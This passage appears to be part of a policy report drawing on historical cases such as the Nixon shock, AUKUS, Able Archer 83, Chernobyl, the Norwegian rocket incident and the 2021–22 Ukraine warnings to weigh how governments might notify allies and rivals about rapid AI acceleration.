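| Cause | Japan, 1971 | France, 2021 | Would a day's notice have helped? |
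|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Washington reversed a policy that Sato had defended for years | France lost a contract and a place in the region's new pact | Very little |
| Secrecy | Assurances from Nixon and Laird | The joint statement of August 30 | No, because the assurances came earlier |
| Late notice | Minutes | Hours | Yes |
| Others told first | China and the Soviet Union | Britain | Only with the Soviet Union |

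The substance of the decision seems to have mattered more than the late notice. Canada and New Zealand, both Five Eyes members, were also outside AUKUS and heard about it late. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, complained that nobody had consulted him. None of them had lost a contract, and none reacted as France did. Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, said Canada was not in the market for nuclear submarines. Being left out was enough to irritate these governments, but France recalled its ambassadors because it had also lost a valuable contract. The official statements collected in the French Embassy in the UK's *France recalls ambassadors to US and Australia over submarines* (2021) object to both the abandoned project and France's exclusion from the partnership, but do not mention that France received only hours of notice.

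Green's reaction in 1971 supports the same conclusion. When Rogers told him that Sato had received several hours' notice, Green replied that the announcement still left Sato in a very embarrassing position. Washington had urged other countries for years to keep their distance from Beijing, and Japan had complied. A few hours' notice would have spared Sato some humiliation and let him prepare a statement, but his policy would still have collapsed.

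The false assurances did separate harm. Sato had cited Nixon's promise when he urged Japanese business leaders to resist Chinese pressure, so the promise led him to commit further to a policy that Nixon was about to abandon. Officials who can't reveal a secret can at least decline to comment, though that may arouse suspicion.

A late warning about AI acceleration might therefore cause only the milder kind of resentment, which Europeans expressed about AI warnings in 2026. The reaction would be much worse if the warning came with a decision that hurt the ally. For example, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China after pressure from Washington. If the United States relaxed its own controls in a private deal with Beijing, Dutch and Japanese leaders would be in much the same position as Sato in 1971.

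### Whether the decisions were worth their price

Nixon's defenders can point out that the visit ended two decades of hostility between the United States and China, and Lord credits the opening with dramatically improving relations between Washington and Moscow. Kusuda, who had watched Sato take the news, concluded that the shock had been good for Japanese diplomacy, because Japan could now keep its American alliance and have relations with Beijing too. He thought the harm was mainly to Japan's domestic politics.

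The case for AUKUS is less settled. Morrison said he would never regret putting Australia's national interest first. His supporters argue that France would have fought to save its contract if it had known about the talks in June, which is plausible with so much money at stake. Later governments in all three countries kept the pact. But Australia is not due to receive its first submarine until the early 2030s, so it is too soon to say whether the pact was worth the compensation and the months of bad relations.

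These arguments justify keeping the negotiations secret, but not waiting until the last minutes or hours to tell an ally. Japan could not have stopped Nixon's visit with a day's notice. France could more easily have caused trouble by going to the press, but it would have struggled to undo in one day what three governments had negotiated over months.

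## Able Archer 1983 and how Moscow read an allied exercise

In November 1983, NATO officers spent five days rehearsing how the alliance would decide to use nuclear weapons, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence officers were watching for signs of a surprise American attack, and Moscow had told them that nuclear consultations among NATO governments were probably one such sign. Some Soviet forces went on alert during the exercise. Able Archer is the best-known case in which a rival may have mistaken allied coordination for bloc mobilization, though historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders were afraid.

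### What the exercise rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual exercise for headquarters staff, with no troops in the field. The 1983 version ran from November 7 to 11. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, quotes a summary of the scenario by NATO's European military headquarters. "Orange", which stood for the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, attacked "Blue", which stood for NATO, and used chemical weapons. On the first day, the officer playing NATO's supreme commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons. He later got permission to strike fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries, but Orange kept advancing. Late on November 9 he asked to strike again. He got approval the next afternoon, and the second simulated strike followed on the morning of November 11.

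The staff were practicing the kind of consultation the allies had promised one another at Athens in 1962. But few governments took part. Small teams in Washington and London responded for the American and British military staffs, and the exercise's directors played the rest of NATO.

In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board identified new features of the exercise, including procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and a change in the simulated alerts. Earlier exercises had kept NATO at general alert throughout, but messages sent before Able Archer 83 moved its forces on paper from normal readiness up through each alert stage. Jones adds that staff practiced moving to an alternate war headquarters, where they wore gas masks and chemical suits. Officers also repeatedly called B-52 missions "strikes", which an eavesdropper could have taken to mean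 nuclear attacks.

Able Archer also came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of much larger maneuvers. For one of these, the United States had flown more than 16,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. But NATO's commander had reduced the nuclear part of Able Archer beforehand, and the NATO summary describes less nuclear activity than in previous years.

### The Soviet search for signs of attack

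In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that they must not miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published his speech from Ukrainian archives. The resulting program was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982. Two months later he told a West German politician that new American missiles, due in Europe at the end of 1983, could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles fired from America.

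Six minutes was too little time to do much, so the KGB tried to detect the decision to attack rather than the launch itself. An alliance needs days to make such a decision, and its leaders have to meet, travel and send messages. An outsider who cannot hear their discussions can still notice their canceled trips or an unusually full White House parking lot.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent detailed orders to its offices in NATO countries. Headquarters estimated that NATO would strike seven to ten days after a preliminary decision to attack, and said that NATO's nuclear consultations were probably one stage of the preparations. It also warned that NATO might disguise an attack as maneuvers. A rival using that estimate could have mistaken a week of unexplained allied consultation for preparation for an attack.

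Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Those in London did not believe an attack was coming, according to the Advisory Board, but they sent whatever matched the list. In March 1984 headquarters praised them for reporting a local campaign for blood donors. The board called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. Stasi records described by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, show that the KGB got funding for 300 new posts to do this work. (The Stasi was East Germany's security service.)

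### The alert and Gordievsky's telegram

The Advisory Board took up the subject because of Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe during the exercise. When he retired in 1989, he complained that the intelligence agencies had never taken the Soviet reaction seriously enough. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Its review stayed secret until October 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained it after a twelve-year effort.

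The board found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From November 4 to 10 the Soviets suspended all military flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Soviet missile forces, later recalled that medium-range nuclear missile units also went on combat alert and received updates on the exercise every six to eight hours.

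Hardly anyone disputes that the Soviets ordered an alert, but there is disagreement about why. Even the CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, written by analysts who thought the exercise was routine, describes the air forces' posture as abnormally high.

Much of the evidence that Moscow was afraid comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. According to CrimeReads, he smuggled the orders of February 1983 out of the embassy in his pocket. He said that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent an urgent telegram to KGB offices in Western Europe, reporting an alert at American bases and asking for signs of an impending attack. He believed Moscow feared that the countdown to a nuclear strike had begun.

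No copy of the telegram has surfaced, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff in 1983, dismissed Gordievsky's revelations as self-serving. But other evidence supports part of Gordievsky's account. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that some officers abroad were reporting every two weeks.

The board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer" but the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It also acknowledged that American intelligence had not seen the large-scale mobilization it expected before a war. Most retellings are less cautious than the board's well-known warning that the United States "may have inadvertently" put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

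### The case against a war scare

In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was hiding an attack. He draws on the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, which the board did not have. Those archives show that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, meant to find out whether computers could help analyze intelligence. A month before the exercise, Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN "have yet to be taken". The services did not settle their final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

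East German and Czechoslovak officers were calm about the exercise. An East German report described much of the script in advance, including the nuclear strikes, and explained that it "does not reflect NATO's actual assessment of the international situation". The Czechoslovak report gave Able Archer little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and thought they would recognize a real order.

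Miles also finds no sign of alarm in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. It held an emergency meeting in September 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic matters. He dates the end of the alert to November 9, when the exercise scenario turned nuclear. Commanders who feared that the exercise was cover for an attack would hardly have relaxed then. He adds that missile crews were told to be more vigilant because of the Soviet national holiday on November 7.

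The National Security Archive takes the other side. It argues that the Politburo's minutes may have missed the discussions that mattered, because Andropov was gravely ill and governed from his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. The Archive also argues that it means little that many Soviet officers could not remember Able Archer, because they generally did not know the exercise by that name. Akhromeyev did not remember it either, but he called Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.

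Eight days after Able Archer ended, Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defense minister, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". That could have been propaganda, since the Soviet Union was campaigning against the new missiles. An article in a confidential General Staff journal repeated the point in February 1984. It is better evidence because it was not written for foreigners, although its writer attributed the difficulty to Western observers.

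The available records don't settle whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. American intelligence could see which units moved but not why. The KGB's orders prove that Moscow wanted its officers to look for signs of an attack, but not that its leaders expected one. The East German and Czechoslovak files show what Soviet allies thought, but Soviet commanders may have known or feared more than they told those allies. Most of the Russian files that could settle the question are closed, and the interviews took place years later, when everyone knew that no attack had come.

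Miles is more convincing about the top leaders. There is no good evidence that they expected an attack, and even the National Security Archive acknowledges that no evidence shows a Soviet launch was imminent. But his argument about the end of the alert is weaker than it looks, because the Advisory Board reports that flights were suspended until November 10 and can say only that the alert was over by the 11th. Soviet commanders probably took precautions against something they thought unlikely. Yesin said that they knew it was an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike.

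Precautions can still be dangerous if the other side responds to them. Perroots saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The board thought this was the right decision but a lucky one, because nobody had told him that Soviet thinking might have changed.

### Which signs an AI briefing would give

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) shows how ordinary diplomacy could look to an intelligence service that feared an attack. It is a later version of the list KGB officers worked from, and Moscow compiled it after the exercise, so it cannot show exactly what they were watching for in November 1983. An allies-first briefing on AI acceleration could easily produce several of the signs it lists.

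| Sign on the KGB's list | How an AI briefing might produce it |
|---|---|
| American leaders appear unannounced in NATO capitals | Envoys fly out to brief heads of government |
| NATO politicians make unplanned visits to Washington | Ministers come to see evidence that cannot leave the country |
| American ambassadors return from NATO capitals together | Washington calls them home for instructions |
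| Governments exchange views through additional channels | Officials move the discussion to military or intelligence networks |
| Officials cancel trips and leave receptions early | A crisis team clears its schedule |
| The president meets the press less often | The White House avoids questions before an announcement |

Kennedy did some of this in 1962, when he abandoned a campaign trip and sent envoys across the Atlantic overnight. Most items on the list are things governments do when trying to keep a secret. A state giving a warning could avoid many of them by using visits and meetings already scheduled.

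NATO's secrecy affected observers differently depending on what they could see. KGB officers in London, who mostly saw the West from outside, sent home alarming fragments that they did not believe, while Rupp, who worked inside NATO headquarters, sent reassuring reports. Soviet-bloc analysts could also compare the exercise with earlier Able Archers. Rival states would have no earlier meetings to compare with a first allied meeting about AI acceleration. If allies began meeting regularly on AI before they had anything urgent to discuss, a later meeting would be less conspicuous.

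The comparison has limits. Soviet anxiety in 1983 had several causes besides the exercise, including the new missiles and an American naval exercise that spring in which aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. China may not watch for the same signs, and its officials did not need such signs to denounce AUKUS as an exclusionary bloc. Allies would also take a much larger risk if they raised their forces' readiness while discussing AI than if they only talked.

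### The reassurances available in 1983

According to Miles, the White House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to signal to Moscow that it was only a rehearsal. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, kept to a busy schedule of ordinary meetings that week. Soviet observers could check where leaders were, which made their absence more credible than a promise, but the signal was easy to miss unless somebody pointed it out.

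The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called on European and North American governments to announce maneuvers of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The rule did not cover exercises confined to headquarters, such as Able Archer, but NATO could have voluntarily described the exercise to Moscow without revealing its codes or targets.

A week after the exercise ended, Reagan considered reassuring Moscow more directly. He wrote in his diary on November 18 that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one. Telling them might not have been enough, since the Kremlin refused to receive the personal emissary he sent the following year. If a government waits until a crisis to open a channel, its rival may refuse to use it.

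Allies could have helped judge the danger, but Washington made poor use of them. Britain, which had Gordievsky's reports, raised the matter with the State Department in 1984. Some American officials suspected that the British only wanted Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) found that the United States later removed every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet response from an intelligence estimate it prepared for its NATO allies. Governments that had taken part in the exercise therefore could not learn from that estimate how Moscow had seen it, and had less reason to ask for changes to the next exercise.

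## Rules and meetings that tell allies and rivals together

Governments notify allies and rivals together about some dangers, though no rule required NATO to tell Moscow about Able Archer. A 1986 treaty requires joint notice after certain nuclear accidents, and Norway gave it before launching a research rocket in 1995. In AI, Britain came close in 2023 when it invited China to a summit on the risks of advanced models. Joint notice works best when the danger threatens everybody, the event is easy to recognize and the notice reveals no secrets, conditions that AI acceleration only partly meets.

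### Chernobyl and the Soviet delay

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*. On the morning of April 28, an employee's shoes set off radiation detectors at Sweden's Forsmark plant. Managers could not find the source and sent about 800 people away from the plant (Kyiv Post's *The discovery*). Reports of high readings reached the national radiation institute around 10 a.m., and its emergency team met half an hour later (Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986)).

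The Scandinavian governments asked Moscow for an explanation. Time magazine reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement.

Soviet leaders had discussed earlier that day whom to tell. Minutes of the CPSU Politburo (1986) show that they knew the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to issue a statement quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested giving "our friends" special information because they bought Soviet equipment for their own nuclear plants. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first.

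The next day, a crisis group of the CPSU Politburo approved one message for the leaders of several capitalist countries and another for the leaders of several socialist ones. Allies and rivals therefore heard at about the same time, largely because Soviet leaders had waited too long to brief anyone in advance.

The television statement gave so little detail that foreigners assumed the worst. The Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident, and UPI (1986) quoted a Western diplomat who thought the statement "almost certainly indicated that the death toll was high". The Politburo had heard that day of one death and one missing worker.

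### The notification convention of 1986

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It requires countries to give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The convention covers accidents at private companies as well as state facilities, and a similar rule for AI would have to do the same.

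The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the release may physically affect. The IAEA then informs all the other members. The order of notice depends on where the fallout may go, so a hostile neighbor downwind can have a stronger claim to direct notice than a distant ally.

The first notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The state must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the likely course of events, the release, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures. An affected state can ask for consultations, but they come after the notice. Each member must name a contact point that is available around the clock.

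The convention does not cover accidents whose effects stay inside one country. Its list of covered facilities and activities includes reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear fuel, but not nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others about accidents outside the convention's scope, but do not have to. The convention sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it has to report.

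That judgment mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. No government reported an accident, so, as in 1986, other countries learned of the release from their own instruments. France's radiation safety institute traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's state nuclear company denied that its Mayak plant, in the southern Urals, was responsible. Even if the release came from Mayak, Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply because levels in most of Europe were too low to endanger health, and the release therefore lacked "radiological safety significance" abroad.

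### The rocket notice that did not reach the radar crew

On December 21, 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about plans to launch three research rockets from Andøya, on the country's northern coast, between January 15 and February 10. One was a four-stage Black Brant XII, which would study the northern lights. The ministry gave the possible launch hours and the areas where each stage would fall, and told the embassies they did not need to reply. Smithsonian Magazine reports that dozens of countries, including Russia, received notice.

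The Black Brant went up on January 25, five weeks after the letter. The crew at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station had never received the message. The rocket's height and range looked to them like those of a Trident II, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Russia put its strategic forces on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and two senior defense officials each received a briefcase for authorizing a nuclear launch. One commander reportedly mistook the falling stages for extra warheads. The alarm ended when the leaders saw the last stage drop into the sea.

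The incident was probably not as close to nuclear war as some accounts suggest. Podvig (2005) notes in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* that Russia never officially disclosed the details, and that its military said the system had worked as intended by stopping the alarm in time. Russia Matters collects other skeptical accounts, including a 1997 report in the newspaper *Izvestia* that the radar officers quickly saw that the rocket was harmless. But even in the skeptics' version, Norway's notice didn't reach the people who needed it.

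It is not clear why the notice did not get through. Russian officials may have lost it, or they may have filed it as routine because Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets. The letter did not indicate that this rocket was much larger than any of them.

Asking for a reply would have helped only a little, because the Russian embassy could have confirmed that it had the letter while the radar crew still knew nothing. The sender has to find out whether the notice has reached the people who will be watching. Four years later, Norway again told Russia about a similar launch. This time Russian sensors tracked the rocket, and a military spokesman calmly announced that it posed no threat (Jamestown Foundation (1999)). The earlier embarrassment had probably made Russian officials handle Norway's notices more carefully.

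A warning about AI acceleration could get lost in the same way. If Washington sent a note to China's foreign ministry, Chinese intelligence officers watching American laboratories might not see it for days, and could meanwhile report the allied meetings to their leaders as sinister. A call between the two presidents would be less likely to get lost, and Washington could ask Beijing to confirm that its military and intelligence chiefs had received the warning.

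### China at the Bletchley summit

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to urge him to reconsider. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), she wanted Britain to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post quotes her as adding that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep any agreement made there. Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

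Truss's doubt would be a serious objection to an agreement that depended on Chinese promises, but it matters less for a warning, which China only has to receive and believe.

On the first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, China joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed on a common approach to identifying and reducing AI risks. On the second day, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a smaller meeting on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and the main AI companies as participants, but not China.

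China's role on the second day was unclear. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that, according to China's ministry, its vice minister Wu Zhaohui attended a ministerial meeting that day. But he was missing from the public events and the group photograph, and China did not back the testing agreement. Neither government would explain why. Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions meant for "like-minded countries".

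Britain brought China into a general declaration about danger, while friendly governments worked on testing among themselves. Those governments also planned to share test results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be available. Evidence of AI acceleration would be much more like those test results than like the declaration.

### The network of AI institutes

When leaders met again in Seoul in May 2024, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) listed the same ten countries and the European Union. That November, governments set up a network of their AI institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, and neither is New Zealand, though New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes.

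The network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, promised the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

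In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and finding out what a model can really do, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI institute (AISI). This work covers how to measure AI but not whom to alert when a result is alarming. The network could still help a state that is giving a warning, because its members have the staff to check American evidence and explain it to their own governments.

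China has started its own organization. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). It had 38 members by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A warning sent through either body would reach mainly one side, so a joint notice would have to go directly to each government or through the United Nations.

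### Whether AI acceleration fits the nuclear model

Radioactive fallout harms allies and rivals alike and gives no advantage to the country it came from. AI acceleration could also harm everybody, including China, if researchers lost control of a powerful system, but as long as they kept control, it would mainly strengthen the United States. Chinese leaders might therefore read the notice as a boast or a threat.

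It would also be hard to agree on what triggers a notice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied an eight-step test to ten incidents to see which it would flag for an international response. The test worked well for distinct, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but poorly for harm that builds up gradually and has no clear beginning, such as psychological harm among chatbot users. Treating such harm as a trigger would lead to constant notices, while excluding it would mean that no notice is ever sent about it. The researchers recommend looking for an abnormal change in the rate of harm.

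Governments could use the same idea for AI acceleration, which is itself a change in a rate. Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one year would be an obvious trigger, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was so close to that threshold, and so uncertain, that governments could have argued for months over whether the company had crossed it. A lower trigger would settle some of those arguments but cause more false alarms.

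Some triggers are easier to recognize. The test used by Gomez and colleagues calls for an immediate response if somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has been hurt. Governments could first agree to report those events and address gradual acceleration later. They would also have to limit exemptions. The nuclear convention leaves out weapons, and if an AI agreement left out military matters in the same way, a state could avoid reporting its AI research by calling it military.

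### Whether joint notice surrenders a lead

One objection to telling allies and rivals together is that allies lose their head start. With a few days' notice, they could protect their laboratories and agree on export controls before China reacted. China would also learn that the American government believed the acceleration was real, and might spend more on automating its own research. The Franck Report made a similar argument for keeping the atomic bomb secret if agreement on control was impossible.

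The usual way to avoid this would be to describe the danger without the method. The nuclear convention mostly calls for information about consequences, and states can supply details in confidence. The table below adapts some of its items to AI.

| In a nuclear notice | In an AI notice | Value to a rival's laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | Which company, since when and how fast | Low, if the company has already published it |
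| Cause | How AI is speeding up the research | High |
| Likely course of events | Forecast of future progress | Moderate |
| Radiation readings | Test scores of unreleased models | Moderate |
| Protective measures | Limits on training or use | Low |

A useful AI notice could leave out the cause and give only rough figures for the forecast and the scores. This kind of partial disclosure has some support. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights without revealing the weights or their own security measures. Canada's AI institute recommends that evaluators explain what a test measured and how, but withhold details that would help people misuse a model.

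A notice that left out the method would be less convincing, because Chinese officials could check little of it. They might guess at the rest, as Western diplomats did after the Soviet statement on Chernobyl. The notice would also unavoidably reveal that the American government is worried, because that is most of its message to China.

Telling China on the same day as the allies, instead of a week later, gives it only one extra week, much less time than a large training run can take. But a week is long enough to try to steal a model, so the United States should tighten security at its laboratories before it tells anyone, including its allies, who might leak the news.

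## The American warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2021–22

In autumn 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a full invasion of Ukraine. Over the next few months, the United States warned a few allied leaders, then Russia itself, then all of NATO and finally the public. This is the fullest modern example of a government briefing others in stages. The warning did not stop the war, but it gave the allies more than three months to prepare.

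### Who heard, and when

In mid-October, President Biden's advisers showed him intercepted communications, reports from spies, satellite images and military maps. The advisers expected Russia to attack on several fronts in winter and seize Kyiv within days, according to *Out of the Shadows*, Frank Leith Jones's 2026 study for the US Army War College. Biden first shared some of this with allied leaders two weeks later, at the G20 summit in Rome.

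| Date | Who heard | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| October 30–31 | Leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy | Some details of the intelligence, from Biden |
| First days of November | Vladimir Putin and his advisers | What Washington knew, and a threat of heavy costs |
| November 2 | Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president | A private warning from Antony Blinken, the secretary of state |
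| November 17 | All NATO members | A less sensitive version of the assessment, from Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence |
| December 3 | The public | Satellite photographs and a forecast of up to 175,000 troops |
| January 12 | Zelensky again | Details of the plan to take Kyiv |

This order does not fit any of the usual types neatly. The United States briefed four major allies before Russia, but gave the other 25 their main briefing about two weeks after it briefed Putin. Neither Jones nor Gurantz (2024), in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, reports that any of these 25 complained about hearing after Moscow. Those that doubted the warning wanted better evidence, and would probably have wanted it whatever the order.

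The dates and the public disclosures are well documented. Accounts of the closed meetings are less certain, because Jones relies heavily on interviews that officials gave to newspapers after the invasion. By then events had proved the Americans right, so they had good reason to remember their own certainty and their allies' doubts.

### Burns in Moscow

Biden sent William Burns, the CIA director and a former ambassador to Russia, to confront Putin. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Discreet Work of CIA Director Bill Burns*, Burns and the American ambassador met Nikolai Patrushev, Putin's national security adviser, and Burns told him that the United States knew of the invasion plans. Putin was isolating in Sochi because of the pandemic, so Burns spoke to him by telephone from the Kremlin. Russia Matters' *William Burns* quotes Burns as saying that he laid out American concerns "in an unusual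 amount of detail". He also warned of "the heavy price that Putin and Russia would pay", as he put it in an interview published by the CIA (2022).

Burns has described the visit with different degrees of certainty. In April 2022 he said that what he heard had troubled him, but suggested that Putin had not yet made a final decision (Myre (2022), *In rare public speech, the CIA director spoke*). In a later talk, he said he had found Putin "totally unapologetic" and had told Biden he was convinced Russia would invade (Russia Matters, *William Burns at George W. Bush Presidential Center*). The accounts are compatible, since Burns could have expected an invasion before Putin had decided on one, but the earlier account leaves more room for the possibility that somebody could still have dissuaded Putin. As late as January 19, when Biden said publicly that he thought Putin would invade, American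 intelligence agencies assessed that Putin had not decided, according to Gurantz.

### What each circle received

American officials removed more of the intelligence as they shared it with more people. One common method is to write a "tearline", a version with some information removed, which gives an ally only a partial picture (Byman, 2025, *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*).

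Biden had seen evidence from spies and intercepts. Haines gave NATO an assessment that her staff had edited for a classified meeting of the alliance. When several allies asked for more proof, the United States and Britain supplied some. Haines, Burns and General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, also shared additional secrets with their counterparts by phone. But American agencies traditionally hold back much of their raw intelligence, because a leak could expose a source. The public received conclusions and photographs without the sources behind them.

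Officials from several agencies chose the secrets they wanted to make public, and intelligence specialists told them which ones they could safely release. The intelligence agencies were reluctant, but the White House argued that exposing Putin's plans early might deny him an excuse to invade.

Ukraine had the most at stake but at first received little detail. Zelensky thought Blinken's warning was too vague, and asked why Washington had not sent better weapons if the danger was so urgent. Later in November the Ukrainian foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, pressed American officials for specifics and got none. Burns did not tell Zelensky until January 12 that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, and fly in troops. American officials delayed partly to protect sources, but Gurantz reports that they also worried that detailed intelligence might enable Ukraine to strike first.

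Ukraine's military had fewer doubts than its president. On November 20 its intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, publicly predicted an attack in January or February and said his assessment was almost identical to the American one. Zelensky had other concerns, including the risk that public alarm would wreck the economy. A state that issues a warning can therefore convince another government's specialists without getting that government to act.

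### Why Britain agreed and France and Germany doubted

The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, was the only one of the four leaders Biden briefed in Rome who found an invasion plausible. British intelligence agencies had reached the same judgment as the Americans. British officials could assess the American conclusion for themselves because their agencies had seen much more of the evidence than most allies had. Byman cites a senior British official who said that people in London and Washington seldom know which of the two countries produced a given piece of signals intelligence. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had also agreed to pool intelligence on Russia with the CIA, Ukrainian military intelligence and the Dutch service.

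French and German officials questioned why Putin would invade, and argued that he had too few troops to occupy Ukraine. Others at Haines's briefing thought the buildup was an exercise, a bluff or preparation for a small attack. These objections were reasonable since, as The Intercept (2022) points out, Russian troops near the border were much easier to monitor than Putin's intentions. The French and Germans were also right that Russia's army was too small, since it failed to take Kyiv and never occupied most of the country. But they wrongly assumed that Putin had reached the same conclusion, and French defense intelligence misjudged him until the attack began.

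The memory of Iraq also weakened the American warning. The United States had justified its 2003 invasion with false claims about Iraqi weapons, and its credibility had not fully recovered. Britain had made similar claims, but France and Germany had opposed the war, which gave them a good precedent for trusting their own judgment over Washington's.

Canada and the three Baltic states also accepted Haines's assessment. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania do not, so access to secrets does not explain every reaction. The Baltic states border Russia or its ally Belarus and spent decades under Soviet rule, which probably made the warning easier to believe.

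According to Gurantz, administration officials later called Haines's presentation a turning point in allied attitudes. In Jones's account, however, the French and German governments were still unconvinced afterward. After about a month of briefings, the allies stopped trying to agree on the evidence. They would all start planning in case the Americans were right, including those who still doubted the intelligence.

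That compromise would suit AI acceleration well. Even if allies argued for months over the conflicting reports from Anthropic and Google, they could meanwhile draft export controls and plans to protect their laboratories, and decide later whether to use them.

### The disclosures and the January talks

On December 3 the White House gave *The Washington Post* a declassified document on the Russian buildup. On January 14 American officials said Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack that it could blame on Ukraine, and in early February they described a Russian plan to film a fake massacre. Gurantz argues that such disclosures helped deny Russia a pretext for war and win support for Ukraine, but concedes that their effect is hard to measure.

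Precise predictions carried a risk. On February 11 the United States disclosed intelligence that pointed to an attack on February 16, and the invasion came on February 24. The eight-day error mattered little because the invasion happened. If Putin had waited until summer, the allies who doubted the warning would have felt vindicated. A government that put a date on an AI breakthrough would run the same risk.

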